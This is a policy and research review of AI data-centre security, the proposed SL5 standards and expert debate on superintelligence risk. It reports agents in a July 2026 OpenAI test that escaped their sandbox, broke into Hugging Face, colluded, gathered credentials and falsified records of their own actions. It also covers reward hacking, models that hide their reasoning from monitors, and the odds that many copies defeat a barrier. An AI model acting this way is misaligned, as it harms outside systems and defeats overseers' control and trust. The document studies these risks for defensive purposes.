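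Skill at hacking matters more for this threat if models are also inclined to break rules. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### The step to superintelligence

People who fear superintelligence make an argument that goes beyond what these tests can show. They argue that a superintelligence would find ways around a barrier that its designers had not thought of. It would also have a reason to look for them, because computing power, information and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal. On this view, people could not rely on any barrier they designed, including the off switch.

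The July incident is a small example. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The agents were not superintelligent, though it helped them that staff were not watching the tests closely.

The argument is too strong if it means that intelligence can overcome any barrier. Even a very intelligent system cannot send data along a cable that does not exist. Defenders of the argument can answer that a completely sealed cluster would be useless to its owners, who would at least have to read what the system produced, and the system might deceive or persuade them. The argument is therefore more convincing about software barriers and human supervisors than about physical barriers.

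The many copies that a large cluster could run would improve such a system's chances. Suppose that each agent has one chance in a thousand of finding a way through a barrier. If 1,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 10,000 agents, the chance exceeds 99.9 per cent. The true chance would be lower, because copies of one model are likely to try similar things. But if the agents share what they find, only one of them needs to succeed. Among OpenAI's agents, for example, a single agent set up the message board that most of the others used.

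Unauthorised copies might also be hard to spot. If each agent needed eight H100s to itself, 700 agents would occupy 5,600 H100s, less than 0.4 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The real share would probably be smaller, because one set of chips can usually serve several agents at once.

However, these copies would depend on chips that somebody else controls. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. The July agents fit that description. Their attack lost most of its force when many of them stopped running on 12 July, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had prepared to continue elsewhere.

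The table separates the steps for which there is direct evidence from those that people infer.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents get out of a test and attack outside systems without instructions to do so | Observed in July |
| Agents with separate tasks cooperate without permission | Observed in July |
| Agents falsify records of their own actions | Observed in July, in small trials |
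| A model takes over a well-designed company network unaided | Observed in a simulation without defenders |
| A model does the same against an alert security team | Inferred |
| Agents gather access and resources because these are useful for many goals | Observed in some of the July agents, but only in pursuit of a test score |
| Agents keep running despite their owner's efforts to stop them | Inferred; METR doubted early in 2026 that they could |
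| A superintelligence defeats any barrier that people design | Inferred |

### Objections and replies

**The agents were in a hacking test.** OpenAI had set them to break into software and had removed safeguards that apply to its customers' agents, so the result may be weak evidence of how agents behave in other work. OpenAI found support for this when it later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software.

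But the agents had been instructed to attack one program through one flaw, and Hugging Face was not part of that task. Some of the behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and submitted it. The first unauthorised messages appeared during training in May, weeks before the ExploitGym runs. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. Before July, METR (2026) was already charting incidents by how far agents had knowingly exceeded their instructions and how much they had done to hide it.

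A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for a large cluster. If 2 per cent of agents would otherwise attack the infrastructure, 0.02 per cent still would after the reduction, or 10 out of 50,000. In July, OpenAI applied its full safeguards to the agents that customers used but not to those it was testing, so its own research systems were less protected.

**The agents were pursuing a test score rather than power.** This is a good reason not to treat the incident as a small-scale takeover attempt. Such an agent has little reason to survive past the test, and agents moved on from Hugging Face when they found nothing there about the scoring. A system with lasting aims of its own would presumably behave differently, but no one has reported finding one in a cluster.

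The motive mattered less to Hugging Face, whose servers the agents broke into regardless, and it may be less reassuring about future models than it seems. While OpenAI was training a model that contributed to the one behind the attack, complex cheating became more common, and the training then reinforced it. Agents may therefore learn, for example, to search for hidden files and probe network settings because this raises their scores, and keep doing it on other tasks. Some of the July agents had already stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that the group might find useful later.

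The security company Recorded Future argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that better management would have prevented the incident. It accepts that the agents carried out a complete attack by themselves, but is more concerned that OpenAI did not monitor them adequately. OpenAI's own review supports the criticism. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but had not switched them on for these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors knowing what had happened.

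The criticism is persuasive about the July agents but less so about much more capable systems, because these monitors work only if a model's written reasoning reveals its plans. The July agents tried hard to alter the records of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning. A system capable of outwitting its guards might disguise its reasoning too.

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers to find weaknesses and repair them. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform for errors. Staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Defenders also have advantages that no attacker can match, because they can inspect the whole system, change it, and cut the power.

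This reply works better against human hackers than against a model inside the cluster. A company can use its best model to defend itself against a criminal gang. If the suspected attacker is its newest model, the company has to monitor it with either an older model, which may be much less capable, or a copy of the new one. The gap between generations can be large; GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its successor always did. A copy would be capable enough but might cooperate with the model it was supposed to monitor. The July agents were quick to cooperate with agents they did not know, most of which were copies of themselves.

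## What protection against states would require

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study that introduced the security levels, judged in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a top-priority attack by a leading state. Two plans for closing this gap appeared in 2026: a draft standard for companies that train frontier models, and a RAND design for data centres that only run finished models.

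### The first SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March for a task force founded a year earlier. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to adopt SL5 now. The first version therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

The draft assumes attackers at the OC5 level, the top of RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to mount such operations against a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They argue that by then the company's best model will be worth more for the research it does internally than for what customers would pay to use it. This makes it easier to accept their most drastic requirement, that the network on which a company develops and runs its most sensitive models have no connection to the outside world.

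The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, so copying out the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger amounts of data would have to leave on encrypted drives.

The table lists some of the main requirements, along with help that companies might need from a government.

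| Area | What the standard requires | Possible government help |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Sealed, shielded rooms with no wireless devices and, where safety rules allow, no windows | Official inspection, since companies would otherwise certify their own rooms |
| Chips | Chips that keep the weights secret even from the server they sit in | Access to the government's trusted suppliers for some components |
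| Staff | Five levels of vetting, and two people with the highest clearance present near the weights | Classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers for background checks |
| Links between sites | Two encryption devices in a row, from different makers | More secure devices that only the government and its contractors can buy |

Security work has to start with the chips and buildings. Chipmakers settle security features early in a design, and today's commercial chips lack some of the features the standard requires. Shielding is hard to add to a finished data centre.

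Staff vetting may be the hardest part for a company to do alone. Under the standard, the most trusted employees would have a new background check every 13 months and accept limits on where they could work afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private firm can get to government clearance, but are unsure it would be enough. They also ask whether privacy laws in US states such as California would allow the necessary monitoring.

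Copying government practice would not solve the problem either. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) explained that a very high proportion of technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens, and that official clearances take too long for the industry. Keeping each project secret from the others, as intelligence agencies do, would slow research too much. Few engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The standard therefore allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links.

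The draft is still far from a complete set of instructions. Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, which should show how much of the standard is practical.

### Running a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower design, for sites that only run trained models to answer requests, which is called inference. The design relies on three techniques.

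Strict partitioning divides the system into parts with few connections between them, so an intruder who took over the part that receives questions would not automatically reach the part that holds the weights.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, so no software can reverse the flow. A model has to receive questions as well as send answers, so one diode is not enough, but separate one-way links let the operator check and limit each direction independently.

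Formal methods use mathematical proof to check that a component meets its specification. For example, a proof could show that a filter passes only messages of up to 1,000 characters in a fixed format. The proof would cover every possible message, including those that testers never try. However, it would cover only what the specification mentions, so the filter could still pass a dangerous instruction in a correctly formatted message. Large programs are also very hard to prove correct, which is one reason to give each component as few features as possible, as RAND recommends.

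These techniques make a site inconvenient to use, because its software stays fixed, its connections are limited, and few people can enter. A company that serves millions of customers and often changes its products could hardly work this way. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND considers the technology proven enough to start building now, though it still calls for detailed design work and prototypes. Nevo also wants to begin with small pilot sites for inference, which could serve as emergency shelters for a model found after training to be critical to protect. But these sites would protect a model only after it arrived, and a thief might already have copied the weights from the training cluster.

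### Why training is harder to isolate

Engineers keep changing the code during training, whereas a finished model can run for months on the same software. In the ByteDance job that consisted of 28 runs in ten days, waiting an hour for approval before each of the 27 restarts would have taken 27 hours, or 11 per cent of the ten days. Engineers could avoid some of that loss by leaving the old version running while they waited, unless it contained the fault they wanted to fix.

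Researchers also like to try out ideas directly on a model, but the SL5 standard bans this kind of interactive coding inside the enclaves. It allows quick experiments elsewhere on the closed network, where AI systems could also write and run research code in confined virtual machines. That is a reasonable compromise for work that doesn't need the weights, but researchers who study a model's internals do need them and would have to submit every program for testing first.

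Training also takes in far more outside data than answering questions does. The standard would require companies to hold all of it in a separate area until software had screened it for attempts to corrupt the model, and to have people review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker, and they require companies to invest in research on better methods.

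**Links between sites** cause a more basic conflict, because training must send far more data over them than a limit meant to prevent weight theft would allow. Each weight has a gradient, so a full set of gradients is roughly as large as the model. Under the ten-gigabyte daily limit used in an earlier example, one exchange for a two-terabyte model would take 200 days, as long as stealing the weights. An ordinary run exchanges gradients at every step. Compression would speed up both the exchange and the theft.

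The standard therefore accepts that training across several sites may prove infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a workaround they call speculative, in which each site would do reinforcement learning separately and staff would carry the gradients between sites on drives once a day. They also ask whether encryption could make fast long-distance links safe enough, in which case companies might not need the drives.

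Automated research could strain the limit even within one building. Imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, the number used by Hendrycks and colleagues, each writing 100 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. Their daily output would be:

10,000 × 100 × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 346 gigabytes

If all of this text had to leave the enclave, the limit would have to be high enough for a two-terabyte model to leave in six days. According to the standard, its method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs. It suggests processing the outputs inside the enclave and sending out only the results. If that cut the outgoing text to one-hundredth of its volume, about 3.5 gigabytes would leave each day.

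Isolation can be disruptive for a company that adds it late, as OpenAI found in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. Some work had restarted by mid-August, but a significant number of jobs involving the new Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

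### Standards and public policy

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, NIST held a two-day workshop on the subject (NIST 2026) and, in the same month, published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson. The workshop programme included a presentation by Thiergart on SL5, a RAND talk on a standard for SL3, and a framework for data centre security from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

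A standard for SL3, which does not cover attacks by states, could be more useful in the short term than one for SL5, because many more companies could afford it.

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has also published a specification, TS 104 033. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it bans remote access to accounts with full control of a machine and requires support for restarting training after an attack. Operators should keep customers who share chips isolated from one another. Developers would be able to keep a verifiable record of how they trained a model, which could help investigators who suspected tampering. The specification covers platforms that host many kinds of AI, including small sites near users, so it is closer to a common minimum than to a plan for resisting states.

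The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, IAPS, made four recommendations to Western governments after consulting 21 experts:

- Develop a security standard for AI data centres in stages, starting with the best current practice and ending with protection against states. Governments could then require it of their suppliers or of foreign buyers of chips, and companies could use it to reassure insurers.
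- Pay for neglected research, for example on chips that leak less information through side channels.
- Arrange for companies and governments to share reports of breaches and near misses.
- Map the components that come from China, then move their production to more trusted places.

Of these measures, reporting breaches seems the easiest. IAPS gives the example of a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023. The company did not report it to the authorities because it judged that the attacker had acted alone, but an intelligence agency might have had information about the attacker that OpenAI lacked.

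Other experts also give information sharing a high priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible measures. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first for importance, which suggests that these leaders do not expect technical defences to be enough. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and would profit from some of the measures.

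The broadest proposals would settle which agency is responsible for the problem. The American Security Project wants the US government to designate AI data centres as critical infrastructure and set minimum standards for their cyber and physical security. ARI (2026) also recommends a designation, but for the whole AI sector. Designation alone would not bring any site up to SL5.

### What companies promise and what they do

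The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that dramatically accelerates research, it recommends security at roughly SL4. It also says that even insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, should not be able to misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

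Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Its plan instead includes a much weaker commitment to unconventional research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, which it calls "moonshot R&D for security". It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats. Anthropic had launched the research projects by April. In November, it announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, so its SL4 recommendation now applies to Anthropic itself.

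GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions of the policy included a stronger commitment, to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. But the security Anthropic promised for its models in 2025 was aimed at non-state attackers, and the July 2026 policy promises to maintain or improve on those protections, so a state could still steal the weights even if Anthropic kept that promise.

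Google DeepMind's promises have become somewhat stronger. Nevo criticised an earlier version of its policy for planning only SL2, which is meant to stop opportunistic professionals, even for models that could help someone cause mass casualties. The April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds a higher "Security Level 2+". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

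OpenAI made no concrete security commitments in the version of its policy that Nevo examined. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the policy, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. It has also adopted more specific rules for its research clusters, though it was still implementing them in August. Under these rules, a single breach should no longer give an intruder access to the internet or to other internal networks. If monitors report that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI introduced the rules mainly to contain its own models, but stronger barriers between networks should also hinder foreign spies.

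There is much less evidence of how secure the companies are in practice. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun work on SL4, while some were well below the rest. Thiergart based the estimate on informal contact with the companies, and it is now 18 months old, so it is a poor guide to any particular company's security today.

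Independent tests would be better evidence, but few testers can imitate an OC5 attacker. A commercial firm can find weaknesses that criminals would exploit, but its failure to break in would be little evidence that a state with secret tools would also fail. Nevo proposes that the US National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack the most important AI systems every three months as an exercise, using methods that private testers cannot use. The companies would then have to fix the most serious problems quickly. They would also have to trust their own government with detailed knowledge of their defences.

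SL5 may also arrive too late for the situation it was meant for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warned that, without a special effort, companies would probably reach the thresholds for automated AI research before they reached SL5. Anthropic's announcement in November came at least a year before the task force's target date. The company's research was not fully automated then, so SL5 could still be ready before the stage that most worries Thiergart and colleagues.

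### Cost and delay

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars to build. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put this year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion. Spending $30 billion on SL5 facilities, for example, would be less than 5 per cent of that. Nevo does not separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the chips and buildings, which could be most of the total.

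Lost time may matter more than money. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for the inference it covers. A company that used a fixed number of chips entirely for monitored inference would therefore get about a sixth less useful work from them. These measures are considerably milder than SL5, but OpenAI had to change systems that were already running, and IAPS argues that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start.

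An example with invented numbers shows when the delay would be worthwhile. Suppose that a company is six months ahead of its rival, faces a 50 per cent chance of theft within a year, and would lose its whole lead if the theft succeeded. Its expected lead at the end of the year is:

0.5 × 6 = 3 months

Now suppose better security slows the company's research by 20 per cent. The company makes 9.6 months of progress while the rival makes 12, so its lead shrinks to 3.6 months. If p is the remaining chance of theft, the expected lead is 3.6 × (1 − p), which is more than three months only if p is below about 17 per cent. If security slowed research by more than 25 per cent, the expected lead would be less than three months even with perfect protection.

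A company that cares only about its lead would therefore want security that slows its engineers as little as possible. It would be ignoring the harm to everyone else if a thief used the model to build weapons, and preventing that harm could justify a much longer delay. People who fear losing control of AI might even welcome slower research, as long as less careful rivals did not overtake the company.

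The uncertainty is also a reason to prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet. Designing a building or a chip with the right features does not slow current research, and the company avoids the daily inconvenience of SL5 unless the threat becomes serious enough. But preparing helps little if the company decides to switch too late. Switching would take up to six months, and a company in a close race will always have a reason to wait another month.

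### Which dangers would remain

SL5 would help most against theft and covert tampering. It would do much less about an air strike or an owner with bad intentions.

| Danger | What SL5 would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Make copying slow and difficult, even for leading states | Copies outside the protected network, such as models that serve customers |
| Theft of research knowledge | Vet staff and keep phones and recorders out of secure rooms | What employees remember |
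| Covert tampering | Check components and run only approved code near the weights | Harmful training data that the screening misses |
| Military attack | Very little | Nearly all of the danger |
| An AI system as intruder | Limit what the system can reach and send out | Deception of the people who use it |
| Misuse by the owner | Stop one employee from acting alone | Anything the leadership approves |

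Protection against theft can conflict with protection against missiles. A company that expects air strikes would want to spread a training run over several distant sites, but the SL5 standard keeps each enclave in one building and may make such a run impossible. Spare copies of the weights in other enclaves would let the company resume training after a strike if it had enough chips there, but they would not keep the original run going. Better security against spies could also make strikes more likely, if Delaney is right that a rival unable to hack a cluster might use missiles instead.

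Protection against an AI system inside the cluster is only partial. A closed network would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face in July, but the first SL5 standard contains no measures specifically for a model that acts against its developers. Thiergart does not believe anyone could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks strong containment would prevent it from immediately copying itself elsewhere or taking over the data centre, which would give people time to find a better solution.

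Nothing in SL5 would prevent the owner from using superintelligence to dominate others. The rule that two people must approve important operations on the weights restrains a rogue employee, but not a board or government that gives both of them the same order. The US government would own Nevo's full-scale facilities, and so would have more control over the models in them.

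## How experts, governments and the public receive the claims

People often argue together that AI data centres need better security, that states may attack them, and that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, but it is possible to accept any one of these claims without the others. A company's head of security may want tighter controls on a cluster and regard superintelligence as science fiction. An air defence officer who has studied the strikes in the Gulf may worry about attacks on data centres without thinking that the models inside them are dangerous. Someone who fears superintelligence may even think that better security hardly matters because superintelligence should not be built at all. Support for one claim in a survey, lawsuit or vote therefore does not necessarily show support for the others.

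### What surveys of experts measure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, covering 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey, conducted in October 2023, asked some of them for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent. Others answered almost the same question, limited to cases in which people could not control the AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers depend heavily on wording.

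Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to reply. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. Suppose the true figure among respondents is 45 per cent and the view is only half as common among everyone else. The share of all invited researchers who hold it would be:

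0.15 × 45% + 0.85 × 22.5% ≈ 26%

Even with that much bias, it would be a common view in the field, though not the majority's.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found more doubt about how soon such systems might arrive. In its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025), 76 per cent of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. About 70 per cent disagreed that research towards it should stop until people could fully control the results. Both surveys predate the advances of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

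AI researchers are not specialists in espionage or air defence, and the studies that consulted such specialists were much smaller. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed most about what the leading states can do, and Gekker and colleagues consulted just over 20 people. These specialists chose or rated defences rather than estimating the chance of catastrophe.

### The sceptical case

The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies, and they reject the idea that it is something like a separate species.

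*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that businesses must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulators before a new AI ability has much economic effect. It acknowledges that attackers face none of these delays, so its answer to misuse is to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became a mainstay of defence. Defence went less smoothly on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could for a while bring down leading websites.

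Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear non-proliferation is costly but enforceable up to a point, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and expect rival states to match the leading models within months.

This is only partly right about training clusters, because the shortage at Horinger shows that chips are a physical bottleneck for the largest training runs. A delay of a few months may also matter a great deal if AI research is accelerating.

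The sceptics' position is compatible with guarding a cluster well. They are wary of government measures that act on harms nobody has yet seen, restrict people who did not cause those harms, or bypass normal lawmaking. A security standard adopted in the usual way raises mainly the first of these concerns, while an emergency power to forbid training would raise all three.

The incidents of summer 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

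Kapoor and Narayanan treat the July break-in at Hugging Face as primarily a security problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest in AI control, which means restraining an agent whatever its aims. They think extra money will achieve more in control than in alignment, which tries to give the model the right aims. Many security practitioners blame the incidents on negligence and say decades-old methods would have prevented them. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known techniques would have stopped the July attack, but expect more capable agents to require new ones.

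Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reported that some researchers were less hopeful and thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main reason for optimism is what they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue agents became public knowledge while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely, so society has had a warning and some time to act on it. This argument is weak because investigators find only the agents that hide badly, so the record can't show how common well-hidden agents are.

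By November, the sceptics were taking recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan distinguish tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, from open-ended research. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is compatible with this because it covers well-specified tasks. A computer could also check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find in November, though finding it was a far greater achievement than passing any test of routine coding. Whether ability at easily verified tasks is enough to automate AI research remains in dispute.

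The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects most of the sceptics' reasoning. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve, and that control is enough without alignment. The point about control matters most for a cluster, because isolating a network does not correct the aims of the model inside it.

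Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that sceptics used to dismiss forecasts about AI because they seemed to require "magical" amounts of money and computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary means. This is a good reason to distrust a feeling that something is impossible, though it is not evidence for any particular forecast.

Both camps have something to lose by changing their minds. The AI Futures Project's reputation depends on its forecasts, and Kapoor and his colleagues have just founded a research organisation, STABL, to study the bottlenecks they expect to slow AI's effects.

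### Senator Warner and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that an Anthropic model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026).

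Warner made the remark briefly at a hearing on other subjects. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists as witnesses a lawyer for a technology trade association, fellows of two think tanks, and a director of the research institute AI Now. None of them spoke for the NSA or Anthropic. The committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) shows that its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, was more concerned with keeping advanced chips out of China.

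Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave Finley a milder account, in which Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to test highly secure government systems. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also stresses that this was an authorised exercise, not a breach by outsiders. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

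The two accounts agree that a test took place and that the model worked fast. They differ on whether the model only found weaknesses or also broke in, and perhaps on how many systems were affected. A model can find a weakness without breaking in, because a system may have further barriers behind the first flaw. Warner's source was a named general in a position to know, but Warner was repeating the general's account from memory or notes. The official's wording was closer to that of a technical finding, but the official was anonymous, and the government has an interest in playing down weaknesses in its own networks. Without the test report, the official's narrower version is the safer one to rely on.

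Some security experts thought others were exaggerating how special Mythos was. More than 100 of them, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories, who were not replying to Warner, wanted the government to lift a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, according to the Associated Press. Many of them used AI for security audits, so they had a professional reason to want access.

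Their argument is also not very reassuring for cluster owners. If Mythos was not unique, other models could find similar flaws, and attackers would have more tools to choose from. How good Mythos was in June now matters somewhat less, because by December AISI had seen newer models take over a much harder simulated network.

### Inside and around the companies

Some of the strongest warnings come from people who work for the developers. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some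 insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

These sources have inside knowledge, but two dozen people cannot show how common a view is among thousands of employees, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Their fears are about what the models might do, so their accounts are evidence about the risk of catastrophe and only indirectly about theft or foreign attack.

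One option under debate is to keep the strongest models for internal use. This could make cluster security more important, because a rival that could no longer distil a model would have to steal its weights. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

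The chief executives have asked for limits too. Sam Altman of OpenAI praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called on the industry to "pace the frontier". His second essay on the subject lists five things he thinks legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026).

Such warnings can serve a company's interests, because they advertise how powerful its models are and any resulting rules would bind its competitors too. But delays cost money, and Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public. Accepting a delay is therefore better evidence of a company's beliefs than publishing an essay. Multiple employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, and some feared that the companies would choose profit over safety.

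In *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer columnist complained in July that few people seemed ready to face the implications of the Hugging Face attack. He disclosed a personal interest, since his fiancé worked at Anthropic. By September, more experts found it plausible that an AI system could break away and pursue its own agenda, according to the Associated Press article *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

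On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the complaint that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

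The signatories had different reasons for signing. They included safety researchers, people who want AI development to go faster, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of predictions that AI will destroy humanity. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings without agreeing that the warnings are true. The Center for AI Safety also campaigns for its own policies, and it chose a moment when investors were paying attention to Anthropic.

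California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has already acknowledged many of the events, so the court may spend more time on what the company should have foreseen and done than on what happened. The state could win without proving anything about superintelligence. A victory would give developers a financial reason to contain their agents, much as the liability that Kapoor and Narayanan want would.

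### The response in Washington

The Trump administration began with a mostly voluntary approach. Around the start of June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agreed. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Warner the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety". Ten days after the signing, the administration issued the directive about foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers to comply. The government was therefore already willing to compel companies when it saw a threat to national security.

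Trump's statements about AI risk changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He has moved towards accepting that AI carries some risk, but has not endorsed binding rules or said he fears a catastrophe.

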